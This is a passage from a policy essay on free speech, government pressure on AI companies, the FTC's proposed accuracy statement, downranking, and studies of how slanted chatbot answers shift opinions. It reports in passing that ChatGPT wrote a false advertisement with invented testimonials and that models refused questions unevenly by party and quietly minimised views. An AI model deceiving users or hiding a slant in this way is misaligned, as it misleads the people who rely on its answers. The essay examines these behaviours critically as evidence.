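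Sunstein points out that even full free speech protection would not cover libel, criminal solicitation or false commercial advertising written by a chatbot. In April 2023 he asked ChatGPT for a false advertisement claiming that aspirin prevents cancer, and it wrote one with invented testimonials. When he asked for the same claim about chocolate brownies, it declined. Government could forbid a company to run either advertisement under the law against deceiving consumers, and the officials who have recently pressed AI companies have relied on the same body of law.

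### When does pressure become coercion?

*Jawboning* is informal government pressure on a private company to suppress or change speech. Much of it is legal. Officials may criticize a company and try to persuade it, but they may not threaten it. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission had been sending book distributors lists of titles it considered objectionable and reminding them that it could recommend prosecution. The commission had no power to ban anything, but the Supreme Court held that it had set up an informal system of censorship.

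The leading modern case is *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo, New York's chief financial regulator, had urged banks and insurers to reconsider their ties to the NRA, a gun rights group, after a school shooting in 2018. The NRA alleged that she had also told one insurer that she would overlook unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. A unanimous Court held that this, if true, would violate the First Amendment. An official crosses the line with conduct that a person could reasonably understand, in context, as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech. The Court found four considerations useful:

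- the official's choice of words and tone,
- whether the official has regulatory authority over the company,
- whether the company perceived a threat, and
- whether the official mentioned adverse consequences.

None of the four is decisive by itself. The NRA's victory was partial, because the Court decided only that the group's allegations were enough for the case to proceed. In 2025 an appeals court held that Vullo was immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

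This kind of coercion resembles a heckler's veto, with the official as the heckler. According to the NRA, Vullo disliked the group's message and pressured companies that could hurt it. An AI company under similar pressure could make its chatbot decline or soften an answer to satisfy the official, and the user would see only the chatbot's response, not the pressure behind it.

That invisibility makes it hard for users to sue. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and five social media users sued, saying federal officials had pressured platforms to remove posts about Covid-19 and other subjects. The Supreme Court ruled against them, 6–3, without deciding whether officials had coerced the platforms. It held that the plaintiffs lacked standing, which requires an injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. The platforms had their own reasons for restricting such posts and had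 begun doing so before some of the official contacts. The plaintiffs could not trace particular restrictions to particular officials or show that further restrictions were likely.

A chatbot user would find this even harder. A social media user at least knows that a post has disappeared and may find an email from an official asking about it. A chatbot's refusal could come from any layer of the system, and an official's complaint might have influenced that layer months earlier. The company could sue more easily because the official pressured it directly, but it may prefer to keep the official happy.

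### Choosing what government buys

In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government." It requires the language models that federal agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user asked for them or can readily see them. The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies, issued the detailed purchasing rules that December. Under those rules, agencies must put these requirements in contracts and get documentation from vendors about how their models work.

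The order is much easier to defend than a general law would be. An agency that buys a chatbot to answer taxpayers' questions can decide how it should answer, just as it can decide what goes in a printed leaflet. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), three groups that campaign for free expression and digital rights and firmly oppose federal control over AI, concede that the order "may well be permissible" for models the government itself procures.

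They object to the order's examples of ideas that distort a model, which include "critical race theory, transgenderism, unconscious bias, intersectionality, and systemic racism". A neutral purchasing rule would not need a list drawn from one side's complaints. Seven months before the order, Sunstein used "No bot shall refer to or use critical race theory" as an example of a law that discriminates by viewpoint. A company that ignores the order loses only federal business, so the order isn't such a law. But officials who apply a standard with these examples attached may find left-wing slant more readily than right-wing slant.

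The government also cannot use its money to control what a contractor says outside the work it funds. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that groups receiving federal money to fight AIDS must adopt a policy opposing prostitution. Congress could decide what its own program would say, but it could not make the groups profess a belief as their own. By analogy, a federal agency could require a particular system prompt for its own copy of a chatbot but could not make the company use it in the public version.

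The two versions may be hard to keep separate. A company can cheaply write a separate system prompt for federal users, but training a separate model costs far more. A company that changes its training to win a federal contract may therefore also change the model everyone else uses, and a court would probably treat that as the company's business decision. The order also gives vendors a less intrusive way to satisfy the neutrality requirement, which is to disclose a model's system prompt or other documentation.

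### Missouri's letters about Trump

In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta, alleging that their chatbots had put Donald Trump last when asked to rank the last five presidents from best to worst on antisemitism. According to Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump*, he threatened the companies with a claim for deceptive business practices. He also demanded "all documents" about suppressing or down-ranking any input to produce "a deliberately curated response", which could cover nearly everything about how a company trains a model.

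Bailey argued that the companies had promised unbiased answers and broken that promise. That argument might work for a false statement of fact, such as a wrong date of birth, but a ranking of presidents from best to worst is a judgment, and the user had asked for one. Evelyn Douek, who teaches law at Stanford, told Platformer that the fraud theory was "performatively ridiculous".

The letters meet most of the considerations in *Vullo*. Bailey had authority to enforce consumer law, he mentioned the consequences, and he said his purpose was to resist a "new wave of censorship targeted at our President". Genevieve Lakier of the University of Chicago argues that an attorney general's authority to enforce consumer protection law does not allow him to threaten an investigation to change how chatbots rank a president. It is less clear whether the companies felt threatened. OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft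 declined to comment or did not respond. Platformer's columnist, who discloses that his boyfriend works at Anthropic, thinks most technology companies have decided to appease Republican officials quietly.

Missouri had been a lead plaintiff in *Murthy*, where it objected to federal pressure on platforms, but its attorney general was now applying similar pressure himself. In March 2025, Republican Representative Jim Jordan had subpoenaed 16 technology companies over whether the Biden administration had pressed them to censor lawful speech in their AI products. The two inquiries may both have been sincere, but a company that received both had reason to worry about either leaving an opinion in its product or removing it.

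Douek observes that officials who write such letters often don't need to win in court. They may obtain embarrassing internal emails, publish them and demand changes. A clear legal rule might therefore fail to protect users. If a company quietly retrains its chatbot to avoid ranking Trump, Missouri has no order to defend in court, and a user has no obvious way to prove what happened.

Courts have ruled against officials when the link between government pressure and a platform's removal of speech was clearer. Techdirt, a technology news site that is highly critical of the Trump administration, reported in April 2026 that a court had found a First Amendment violation after Attorney General Pam Bondi demanded that platforms remove speech and boasted about it on television. Meta and Apple had taken down groups and apps she disliked. An official's public boasts provide much of the evidence of causation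 that the plaintiffs in *Murthy* lacked.

### The Federal Trade Commission's proposal

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the main federal law against deceiving consumers, has since proposed a more careful version of Bailey's theory. The FTC (2026) announced on July 1 that AI companies might break the law if they distort their systems' outputs to achieve undisclosed ideological objectives. Both sitting commissioners voted to seek comments on the proposal. In December 2025, Trump had ordered the agency to issue such a statement.

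PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) sets out the argument. Under a test the FTC has used since 1984, a company deceives consumers if its claim or omission is likely to mislead a reasonable person about something that matters to their decision. AI companies have told the public, directly or by implication, that their systems are designed to give the best answers they can. If a company secretly trains its system to prioritize another aim, its product doesn't match that claim. Ordinary factual errors don't count as deception, because the system was still meant to be accurate. The statement's main example is a company that overrides correct facts to remedy what its developers consider "historical injustices".

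A company that disclosed its chosen slant could keep it. Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) reprints a passage in which the FTC requires the company to make clear that it "is prioritizing objectives different than those consumers requested or would otherwise expect". A line in the terms of service would not be enough, and a more surprising slant would require a more prominent and persistent notice.

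The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) was still a proposal at last report. Comments closed on July 31. On August 19, the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) described the statement as proposed, and the Federal Register entry still did at the end of the month. Adopting it would not create a new legal duty. *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026), a commentary by the law firm BCLP, explains that a policy statement is normally the least binding guidance an agency can give.

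The proposed statement could still affect behavior. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) warns that, once adopted, it would create a risk of enforcement for developers and for businesses that adapt or deploy their models. Any perceived ideological bias could prompt an inquiry. Under *Vullo*, the statement looks less coercive than Bailey's letters because it doesn't threaten a named company over a particular answer. But the agency issuing it can investigate companies, and the commission in *Bantam Books* couldn't ban anything either.

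PPC Land notes that the statement doesn't define where routine safety training ends and ideological steering begins. A company would have to guess, and the safest guess is whatever the current commissioners would like. The company would be predicting the regulator's hostility, much as officials in Forsyth County had to predict the crowd's.

The FTC argues that a state ban on "algorithmic discrimination" could push companies to distort accurate outputs to make results more even between groups, and that a company that did so secretly would be deceiving consumers whatever its reason. Colorado replaced its original AI law in May 2026, after Elon Musk's company xAI sued and the Justice Department joined the suit, but the FTC thinks the new version, which takes effect in January 2027, "poses many of the same concerns". Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation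 reply that the FTC has not identified any state law that requires deception. No court has ruled on whether federal deception law overrides Colorado's law.

### Is a neutrality rule itself viewpoint control?

The three groups argue that the FTC's proposal would have the government decide which opinions are distortions. They say there is no unaltered model to return to, because turning a pretrained model into an assistant always requires people to choose which answers are better. A statement about the boiling point of water can be accurate or inaccurate, but they see no clear way to apply those terms to a model's behavior as a whole or to a search engine's ranking.

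They also point to the FTC's examples, which mention two aims of the political left, correcting historical injustices and pursuing "so-called 'equity'". A commission with different members could apply the same theory to a model's treatment of vaccines or the climate, and the groups write that they would oppose that too. They compare the proposal to an agency ordering newspapers to be accurate or carry a prominent warning about their ideology. Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) instead cites a precedent from the FTC's own history. In 1978 the agency proposed limits on advertising sugary food to children, the Washington Post's editorial board mocked it as a "national nanny", and Congress cut back its powers.

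The newspaper comparison is powerful, but it overlooks that the FTC proposes to punish only companies that hide a chatbot's slant while advertising accuracy, not to ban slanted chatbots. If a newspaper advertised itself as independent while secretly letting an advertiser rewrite its product reviews, few people would defend it on free speech grounds. The groups themselves support action against false claims about what an AI product can do, and they say the usual remedy is for the company to stop making the claim.

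Much therefore depends on what the companies have promised. The FTC quotes Anthropic's description of Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure" and xAI's description of Grok as "truth-seeking", and it infers an industry-wide promise. The groups reply that these are different promises, which help customers choose between products, and that the FTC offers no survey of what consumers expect. The FTC's statement does say that over 90% of users do no further fact-checking, a figure from a Forbes column that cites Anthropic's research. Even if the figure is right, it shows that people rely on chatbots, not that they expect them to be free of values. The FTC would have a much better case against a company that explicitly promised political neutrality and secretly trained its model to favor a party.

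People who want more protection for listeners base their case on that reliance. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, argues in its comment on the proposal, *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), that the integrity of AI systems has become a consumer protection issue because Americans increasingly get information through them. City Journal, a conservative magazine, worries that public debate could narrow if the main systems all lean the same way, though it acknowledges that such a slant need not be deliberate.

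The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, makes the best version of this argument in *AI Transparency*. It writes that people noticed Google's ideological changes to its AI only because the changes produced obvious historical mistakes. It thinks the same impulses shape answers about politics and culture, where readers have no objective benchmark for detecting them. This is a real problem, especially when a chatbot leaves an argument out.

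If nobody can say objectively what an unslanted answer about abortion looks like, an FTC official can't either. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* notes that there is no accepted definition of neutrality across disciplines and that many critics think true neutrality is impossible. An official who enforced neutrality would have to rely on some view of what counts as balance, and would probably notice departures from his own view first.

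The FTC's theory also fits awkwardly with *Moody*. It targets deliberate steering and exempts mistakes caused by technical limits, but a company has its best claim to be expressing something when it steers deliberately. A company's decision that its chatbot should emphasize racial injustice, or patriotism, looks much more like an editorial choice than a bias the model picked up from the internet does. Unintended bias is easier to regulate without overriding anyone's message, but the FTC does not propose to treat it as deception.

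Listeners' rights can support either side, so appealing to them does not settle the matter. In his essay for the Blog of the APA, Brown imagines a government that bans any chatbot whose developer cannot show that it is politically unbiased and presents diverse views on controversial issues. Users could still type whatever they liked, but they might lose information that they have a right to receive under Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights and Article 19 of the International Covenant.

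Brown draws on the philosopher Rubén Marciel, who bases the right to information on two democratic interests. Citizens have an interest in being well informed, and in other citizens being well informed, so that they don't support harmful or unjust policies. If government serves those interests best by staying out, Brown's imaginary ban violates the right. But if serving those interests requires government to improve what people hear, it might owe its citizens the ban. Someone who objects to regulation in the name of users' rights may therefore be relying on a principle that requires regulation.

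American law contains the same tension. Sunstein supports his listener argument with a passage from *Red Lion Broadcasting v. FCC* (1969) about the public's right to receive ideas. There the Supreme Court upheld a government rule requiring broadcasters to cover public issues fairly and give airtime to opposing views. The Court relied on the scarcity of broadcast frequencies, and in 1974 it struck down a similar rule for newspapers, even though critics argued that a few owners controlled the market. Only a handful of companies make leading chatbots, but no physical limit keeps others out, so chatbots are probably closer to newspapers. Under current doctrine, the case against a neutrality mandate is therefore stronger than the case for one, though Brown is right that an appeal to listeners cannot establish the case against it alone.

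Opponents and supporters of the FTC's proposal both favor more disclosure. The three groups think a law could probably require companies to publish their system prompts. The text already exists, so a company could reveal it without taking a position. In a 2026 study that the groups cite, 89% of participants favored some transparency of this kind. But the groups consider it a forced confession to make a company announce that it has subordinated accuracy to ideology. The America First Policy Institute also wants companies to disclose their training data sources and "the values and behavioral objectives" built into their systems. Disclosing those values and objectives could amount to the kind of statement the groups oppose.

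The Supreme Court has allowed government to require "purely factual and uncontroversial" disclosures about commercial products, and a system prompt fits that description better than an account of a company's ideology does. Disclosing system prompts would also have exposed the instruction change that led Grok to bring up South Africa unprompted. It would reveal much less about a preference a model learned from its raters, because no one wrote that preference down.

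## Is giving a view less prominence different from removing it?

Social media companies faced this question before AI companies did. A company that dislikes a post can delete it or downrank it, which means leaving it up but showing it to fewer people. Many people who would object to deletion accept downranking. An AI assistant makes a similar choice when it puts an unpopular view in a short paragraph at the end of an answer instead of declining to discuss it. But its users are less able than social media users to find what they are missing.

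### Free speech and free reach

In August 2018 President Trump accused Google of rigging its search results against him. Renée DiResta, who studies propaganda and rumors online, responded with an essay, "Free Speech Is Not the Same As Free Reach", arguing that people have a right to speak but no right to have an algorithm spread their words. That October, *Algorithmic Megaphones and Free Speech* (2018), a Berkman Klein Center notice about another of her articles, asked whether a right to speech is the same as "the right to reach millions of people".

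DiResta's best example, from the podcast transcript *Debating social media content moderation* (FIRE), is that platforms used to recommend anti-vaccine groups to new parents who had never searched for the subject. If a platform stops recommending these groups, people who look for them can still find them. DiResta divides a platform's tools into removing a post, reducing its reach, and informing readers with a label or fact-check. She thinks removal mostly backfires because it turns the post into forbidden knowledge, while a label is a form of counterspeech.

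In *Do Not Recommend?* (2022), Gillespie traces how companies came to rely on the second tool, which he calls reduction. Facebook announced its policy in May 2018 and YouTube followed in January 2019, both after about two years of criticism for spreading misinformation. YouTube said it would recommend fewer videos that came close to breaking its rules or could misinform people in harmful ways, such as those promoting phony miracle cures or claiming the earth is flat. The videos would stay available to anyone who searched for them. Later that year, YouTube reported that Americans were spending 70% less time watching such videos through recommendations from channels they didn't subscribe to. Outsiders could hardly check the figure, since YouTube decided which videos counted.

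To find these videos, YouTube pays people to rate a sample and then trains a program to imitate their ratings. A bad score counts against a video when the system chooses what to recommend. Gillespie distinguishes three degrees of reduction:

- The company leaves the video out of the pool of candidates, so nobody ever sees it recommended.
- The company keeps it in the pool but ranks it lower, so it may still reach people whose interests it closely matches.
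- The company does either of these only for some users, such as younger ones or those in a particular region.

For someone who has never heard of the video, the first degree is almost the same as removal.

In *Freedom of Speech, Not Reach*, published in April 2023, Twitter (which became X later that year) admitted that it had not been open about limiting posts in the past. It promised public labels showing that it had limited a post's reach and which policy the post might have broken. According to X's *California Terms of Service Report* for the second half of 2024, X may drop a labeled post from search results and timelines, rank it lower among replies, or stop people from liking or reposting it. It may also confine the post to the author's own profile, where few people would come across it by chance.

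### The case for downranking

Defenders of downranking often start from the idea that nobody is owed an audience. Arc Digital's *Are Algorithms Incompatible With Free Speech?* defines free speech as a right to say what one wants without unjust interference. On that definition, a platform that declines to boost a post interferes with the author only if it owed them a boost.

A platform that ranks posts also can't avoid favoring some of them, because moving one up moves others down. DiResta points out that a ranked feed has no neutral baseline. The Future of Free Speech's *I Built This Algo Brick by Brick* (2025) compares an internet without algorithmic curation to a library with no catalog, sections or staff.

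Downranking is also easier to undo. During the pandemic, platforms blocked claims that Covid-19 had leaked from a laboratory. DiResta, who supports a good deal of moderation, calls this a very bad decision because nobody had shown that the claim did any harm. If platforms had ranked the claim lower instead, anyone interested could still have followed the argument, and the platforms could have restored its ranking as opinion shifted.

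A user may have no claim to a large audience and still have a fair complaint if a platform shrinks that audience because of the user's opinion. Similarly, an employer owes nobody a promotion but still wrongs a worker by denying one because of the worker's religion. In both cases, the complaint is about the reason for the decision, as it is when someone alleges a heckler's veto, so the argument about what people are owed is weaker than it seems.

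Companies sometimes have self-interested reasons for downranking a post instead of removing it. Platform employees told Gillespie that reduction carries less political risk than removal, because conservative critics protest loudly when a platform deletes their posts. A company that downranks a post can therefore be placating two hostile audiences, one that wants the post gone and another that would be furious if it were removed. The company can also keep earning advertising revenue from people who seek the post out.

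### Why it is hard to contest

An author can see when a platform has deleted a post. If the platform instead shows the post to half as many people without saying so, the author sees only that it did poorly, as most posts do. Users call this shadow banning, and they often suspect it, sometimes correctly.

Gillespie argues that even an honest company would struggle to report how much it had reduced a post's reach. How far a post travels tomorrow depends on who sees it today, so the effect of a small early reduction can grow. There is no "normal" reach for comparison, so nobody can say how far the post would have gone otherwise. In 2022, platforms' regular transparency reports did not cover reduction. Gillespie calls it "disheartening, even reprehensible" that much of the evidence came from surveys of people who thought a platform had shadow banned them. He doesn't oppose reduction and thinks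 it may be the most mature step platforms have taken. But in his view it has all the problems of removal, including bias and unaccountable power, and makes them harder to see.

Nico Perrino, who hosted the podcast for FIRE, suspects that platforms' restrictions on opinions about Covid-19 damaged trust in public health agencies, and that people resent double standards more than strict rules. Jonathan Rauch, a writer who defends moderation, asked him whether it would help if outsiders had to use a public register when they report posts to platforms. Perrino thought it would build trust, though he wasn't sure anyone should require it. Such a register would show who had objected to a post, which people who allege a heckler's veto usually can't prove.

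### How the law treats reduced visibility

American courts give little weight to the fact that a speech restriction is milder than a ban. In *United States v. Playboy Entertainment Group* (2000), the Supreme Court struck down a law that led many cable operators to carry sexual channels only late at night. The Court described the difference between burdening speech and banning it as "but a matter of degree". It struck down the parade fee in Forsyth County for a similar reason, although the fee did not ban marches.

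Private companies have much more freedom. YouTube hid some videos by PragerU, a conservative media organization, from users who had turned on a filter for mature content. In 2020 a federal appeals court rejected PragerU's First Amendment claim because YouTube is not a state actor. Under *Moody*, the amendment may even protect how a platform ranks content. *Amplified Speech*, a law review article, finds that First Amendment law otherwise contains little about amplification and has treated it inconsistently. The article also insists that there must be some right to speak to other people, which limits how far anyone can separate speech from reach.

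Withrow and Weissmann (2025), in a study for the R Street Institute, sort proposed laws on algorithms into rules about platform design, liability and transparency. Liability is appealing because people often reason that platforms are responsible for what they choose to amplify but not for what users say, as the lawyer Daphne Keller notes in *Amplification and Its Discontents*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. But a platform facing liability for promoting a lawful opinion would have a strong reason to bury it, so government would achieve indirectly what it could not order.

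HB 20, the 2021 Texas law at issue in *Moody*, treats both downranking and removal as censorship when they are based on viewpoint. It forbids the largest social media platforms to "censor" users because of their viewpoint, and it defines the word to include "de-boost" and "deny equal access or visibility to". A platform therefore censors a post under the law if it shows the post to fewer people because of the opinion expressed.

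The European Union's Digital Services Act allows platforms to demote posts, but a platform that removes or demotes a post because it is illegal or breaks the platform's rules must give the user a clear and specific statement of reasons. On all but the smallest platforms, the user can then complain to the company and take the dispute to an outside body. The Act's preamble mentions shadow banning by name. In July 2024 an Amsterdam court ruled for Danny Mekić, a paying user whose account X had made harder to find. The court held that X had broken its contract with him and had not given him the explanation the Act requires.

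The European approach answers the strongest objection to downranking without forcing platforms to treat every post alike. But both laws protect people who have posted something on a platform. Someone who asks an assistant a question hasn't posted anything, and the assistant writes the answer itself. If the assistant gives a view only one grudging sentence, the Act's duty to explain demotions probably doesn't apply.

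### One answer instead of a list

*From SERPs to Sound* (2026), an experiment on search pages and AI-generated podcasts, used ten search results for each topic, five on each side. Changing the order of the results was enough to make a page heavily favor one side. Even on the most lopsided page, a determined reader could scroll down and find the five results for the other side.

An assistant usually gives the user a single answer. Some assistants add links, but they choose those too. If the answer leaves out an argument, a reader who relies on that answer will not find the argument by scrolling down. The argument still exists elsewhere, as a downranked video still exists on YouTube, but for this reader omitting it has the same effect as removing it.

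A view can lose prominence without any pressure from a hostile audience. *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* warns that imbalances in training text will lead assistants to spread majority accounts of history and science far more often than minority ones. Future models may train on these answers and narrow the range of views further.

YouTube defended reduction by distinguishing what it hosts from what it recommends. The nearest equivalent for an assistant is the difference between what it will write on request and what it volunteers. If an assistant barely mentions the case against a policy but writes that case out fully and fairly when asked, it has only reduced the view's prominence. If it also declines the direct request, or answers with a weak version full of warnings, the user can't get around the reduction by asking. A search engine would do something similar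 if it buried a page even when someone typed in its exact title.

The argument that nobody is owed amplification is also less persuasive for AI assistants. DiResta's new parents had not asked about vaccines, so the platform was pushing content on them. Someone who asks an assistant for the arguments on both sides of a question has an interest in receiving both, whether or not anyone is owed an audience.

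It is easier to check whether an assistant gives a view less prominence than whether a feed does. People can ask an assistant the opposite question and compare the two answers, but there is no way to rerun a week on X to see how a post would have done under a different ranking.

### Sixty words out of four hundred

Suppose a user asks an assistant whether a city should add fluoride to its drinking water. The assistant writes 340 words on why the city should, then 60 on the opposing view. Those 60 words begin with a caveat that most health authorities disagree and end by advising the user to consult a dentist.

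The opposing view gets 60 of 400 words, or 15%. If the two caveats take 25 of those words, 35 remain for the argument itself, just under 9% of the answer. A reader who stops after 340 words sees none of the opposing case. The percentages don't measure whether this is fair, because that depends on how much space the view deserves.

Now suppose the assistant tells the user that it won't present the opposing case. It says that opponents have published arguments about possible harm to children's development and that reviews of the research discuss them. The answer gives no space to the arguments themselves, but the user knows what is missing and where to look.

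Which response leaves the user better off depends on what is in the 35 words. If they clearly state the opponents' main argument, the user learns it and can ask for more. If they state only that "some people remain concerned", the user learns less than from the open refusal and may believe they have heard both sides. An answer that omits the opposing view without telling the user is worse than either.

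Following the example of X's labels, the assistant could add a sentence of about twenty words saying that it has kept the opposing case short and will set it out in full if asked. This would remove most of the concealment, provided the assistant kept the promise.

### Do order and slant change opinions?

Giving a view less prominence matters because order and emphasis influence people. The best-known early evidence of this came from search engines. In 2015 Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson published five experiments with 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India. In the first few, Americans searched for information about two candidates for prime minister of Australia. Most of them knew little about either candidate. Rankings that favored one candidate could raise the number of people who preferred that candidate by 20% or more. When the researchers moved one result favoring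 the opponent near the top, fewer participants noticed the bias, but the ranking still changed their preferences. A brief mention of the other side may therefore make a slanted answer look fairer than it is.

In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) tested the AI summaries that now appear on search pages. They showed 2,004 American adults a mock search page about raw milk, fluoridated water, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Every page on a topic had the same twelve results, of which four stressed benefits, four stressed harms and four were neutral. Most participants also saw a 100-word summary that covered only the benefits or only the harms. All of its information also appeared in the results below it.

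The summaries shifted people's attitudes toward the side they presented by about 0.4 points on a six-point scale. That is 0.25 standard deviations for summaries of benefits and 0.27 for summaries of harms, where 0.2 is conventionally considered small. The summary's position mattered less. Moving it from the middle of the page to the top added 0.10 for benefits, which could have been chance, and 0.17 for harms. Position had no detectable effect on what people intended to do or which policies they supported. This suggests that leaving an argument out of an answer may matter more than putting it last, though the researchers moved a whole summary around a page and did not reorder the arguments within it.

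Slant can shift readers' opinions even when every fact is right. Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, had 1,912 Americans read either Wikipedia summaries or accurate GPT-4o summaries about a 1919 general strike in Seattle and student protests in 1968. GPT-4o's default summaries left readers more liberal than Wikipedia's did, by 0.14 standard deviations, or a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. Deliberately liberal summaries had twice that effect, and deliberately conservative ones moved readers 0.13 standard deviations in the conservative direction. The study used only two events and one model.

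Results from conversations are less consistent. In *Hidden Persuaders*, Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024) had 695 registered American voters discuss politics with one of three chatbots for five exchanges, while 240 others wrote down their own thoughts. Nobody told the chatbots to persuade anyone. Participants divided 100% between Joe Biden and Donald Trump before and after, and Biden's average share among chatbot users rose from 50.8% to 52.4%. Compared with the control group, the gain was between 1.5 and 2.3 percentage points, depending on the chatbot. Some Trump supporters moved toward Trump and complained that the chatbot was biased.

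In a separate test of 18 models, Potter and colleagues found both unequal prominence and refusals on the same questions. The models declined 36% of questions about the negative effects of Biden's policies but only 17% of those about Trump's. When they did answer, their responses averaged 144 words for Biden and 165 for Trump. The study can't show that these differences caused the change in voters' preferences, and companies have since replaced the models.

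*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) reports a stricter test of the same question. In the experiment, 1,523 Americans chose whether to support or oppose policy proposals on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. For each topic, they were randomly assigned to decide either straight away or after discussing the proposal with a chatbot for three minutes. When the researchers secretly told the chatbot to argue for one side, participants moved toward that side by 10.6 percentage points more than after an ordinary conversation. Ordinary conversations had no detectable effect, even though the researchers had picked models that leaned left or right on the topic. A chatbot told to present both sides didn't move people either.

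The two results may be compatible. Aldahoul and colleagues designed their study to rule out effects above a certain size, and a shift as small as the one Potter and colleagues found could fall below it. The studies also asked different questions, one about a choice between two famous politicians and the other about a yes-or-no view of a policy. Together they suggest that an assistant with an unintended lean has at most a small effect in one conversation, while one told to argue a side can have a substantial effect. Fisher, Feng and colleagues also built deliberately liberal and conservative chatbots for *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, and users' decisions moved toward their chatbot's side.

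A reputation for bias can also make a chatbot less persuasive. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) measured how far chatbots could talk people out of misconceptions. On a scale from 0 to 4, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points among people who received no warning and by 0.86 points, or 28% less, among those who first read a strong warning that the chatbot was politically biased. If people notice that a company quietly plays down one side's views, its chatbot may therefore become less able to correct that side's errors.

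### What short experiments leave out

Nearly all these studies measured opinions within minutes. Aldahoul and colleagues expect the effect of one conversation to fade within days or weeks, as those of campaign advertisements usually do. But people may consult an assistant every day, whereas they see an advertisement only a few times, so small effects could also build up. Some effects of conversation do last. Potter and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Thomas Costello and colleagues in which talking to GPT-4 reduced belief in conspiracy theories for more than two months, although that chatbot was set up to persuade people.

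The settings were also artificial. Xu and colleagues showed participants a page they hadn't searched for, with results they couldn't click. Aldahoul and colleagues chose the topics their participants talked about. Real users phrase their own questions, often in ways that reveal what they already think, and they can check an answer or ignore it. Xu and colleagues found that summaries of benefits had more influence on people who knew less about the topic, so an average across all users may understate the effect on those least able to notice an omission.

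The size of a change in opinion also doesn't show whether the reader moved toward the truth. A reader who becomes more favorable to fluoridation after a one-sided answer may have moved toward it or away from it. Measuring opinion change would also miss a user who finishes the 400-word answer with the same opinion but never learns the other side's best argument. These experiments measured attitudes, intentions and votes, and did not test whether participants could state the case they had not seen.

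## How much space should an assistant give a minority view?

The fluoridation answer described above gave opponents 60 of its 400 words. An equal split would give them 200, while a split based on dentists' opinions would give them far fewer. Legislators, encyclopedia editors, broadcasting regulators and AI researchers have each proposed standards for such cases, and these often conflict.

### Equal time and false balance

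The simplest standard in American election law is Section 315 of the Communications Act of 1934, which requires a station that gives one candidate airtime to offer the same opportunity to rivals for the same office. Nobody has to judge the candidates' merits, so the rule is easy to check and hard for a hostile official to abuse. But it treats serious and hopeless candidates alike. In 1959 the Federal Communications Commission decided that Chicago stations owed airtime to Lar Daly, a perennial candidate who campaigned in an Uncle Sam suit, because they had shown news footage of the mayor. Congress exempted news programs from the rule later that year.

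Equal time is even harder to apply to opinions than to candidates. A ballot lists the candidates, but someone must decide how many opinions there are on an issue like immigration, which could have two sides or eight.

Reporters who quote one person from each side follow a looser version of the same rule. *Balance as Bias* (2004), by Maxwell Boykoff and Jules Boykoff, studied the effect on climate coverage in a random sample of 636 articles about global warming that four leading American newspapers published between 1988 and 2002. Among those that dealt with humanity's contribution to warming, 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing and the view that natural fluctuations explained all the warming. Another 35% presented both views but emphasized the human role, 6% emphasized doubts about it, and 6% presented only the human role.

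The Boykoffs called this balance a form of bias because climate scientists were far from evenly divided. It is usually called *false balance*, which means presenting two positions as equally supported when the evidence strongly favors one. An article can mislead readers about the state of the science this way even if it quotes everyone accurately.

The evidence for human influence on the climate grew stronger during the study period, so an evenly divided article was less misleading in 1989 than in 2001. As late as 1995, the UN's climate panel wrote only that the balance of evidence suggested a discernible human influence. In a follow-up study, Maxwell Boykoff found that the habit of dividing articles evenly had largely disappeared from American newspapers by 2006.

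### Due weight and due impartiality

Wikipedia's neutrality policy avoids false balance by asking editors to give each significant view *due weight*, meaning space in proportion to its support among reliable sources. Editors are supposed to ignore how common the view is among the general public or among themselves. Jimmy Wales, one of the site's founders, offered a rule of thumb in 2003. Editors should easily find a majority view in standard reference works, and they should be able to name prominent supporters of a significant minority view. A view held by a tiny minority does not belong in the encyclopedia, except perhaps in an article of its own. For example, the article on the Earth need not discuss the belief that it is flat, but another article can.

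The weakness of due weight is that someone has to choose the reliable sources. Editors who dislike a view could exclude the publications that support it, then accurately report that the remaining sources don't support it. Larry Sanger, a co-founder of Wikipedia, has argued for years that the site is no longer neutral, partly for this reason.

Even a well-chosen list of sources changes slowly. In the early 1980s, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren argued that a bacterium caused most stomach ulcers, which specialists generally blamed on acid and stress. They won a Nobel Prize in 2005. Encyclopedia editors who wait for specialists to change their minds are doing their job, but a doctor treating an ulcer in 1985 would have wanted to know about the bacterium and how strong the evidence was, however few colleagues accepted it.

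British broadcasters follow a more flexible standard called *due impartiality*. Ofcom, the British regulator, defines "due" as adequate or appropriate to the subject and the type of program. Coverage of major political controversies must include a suitably wide range of significant views, but the rules do not require broadcasters to divide time equally or include every argument.

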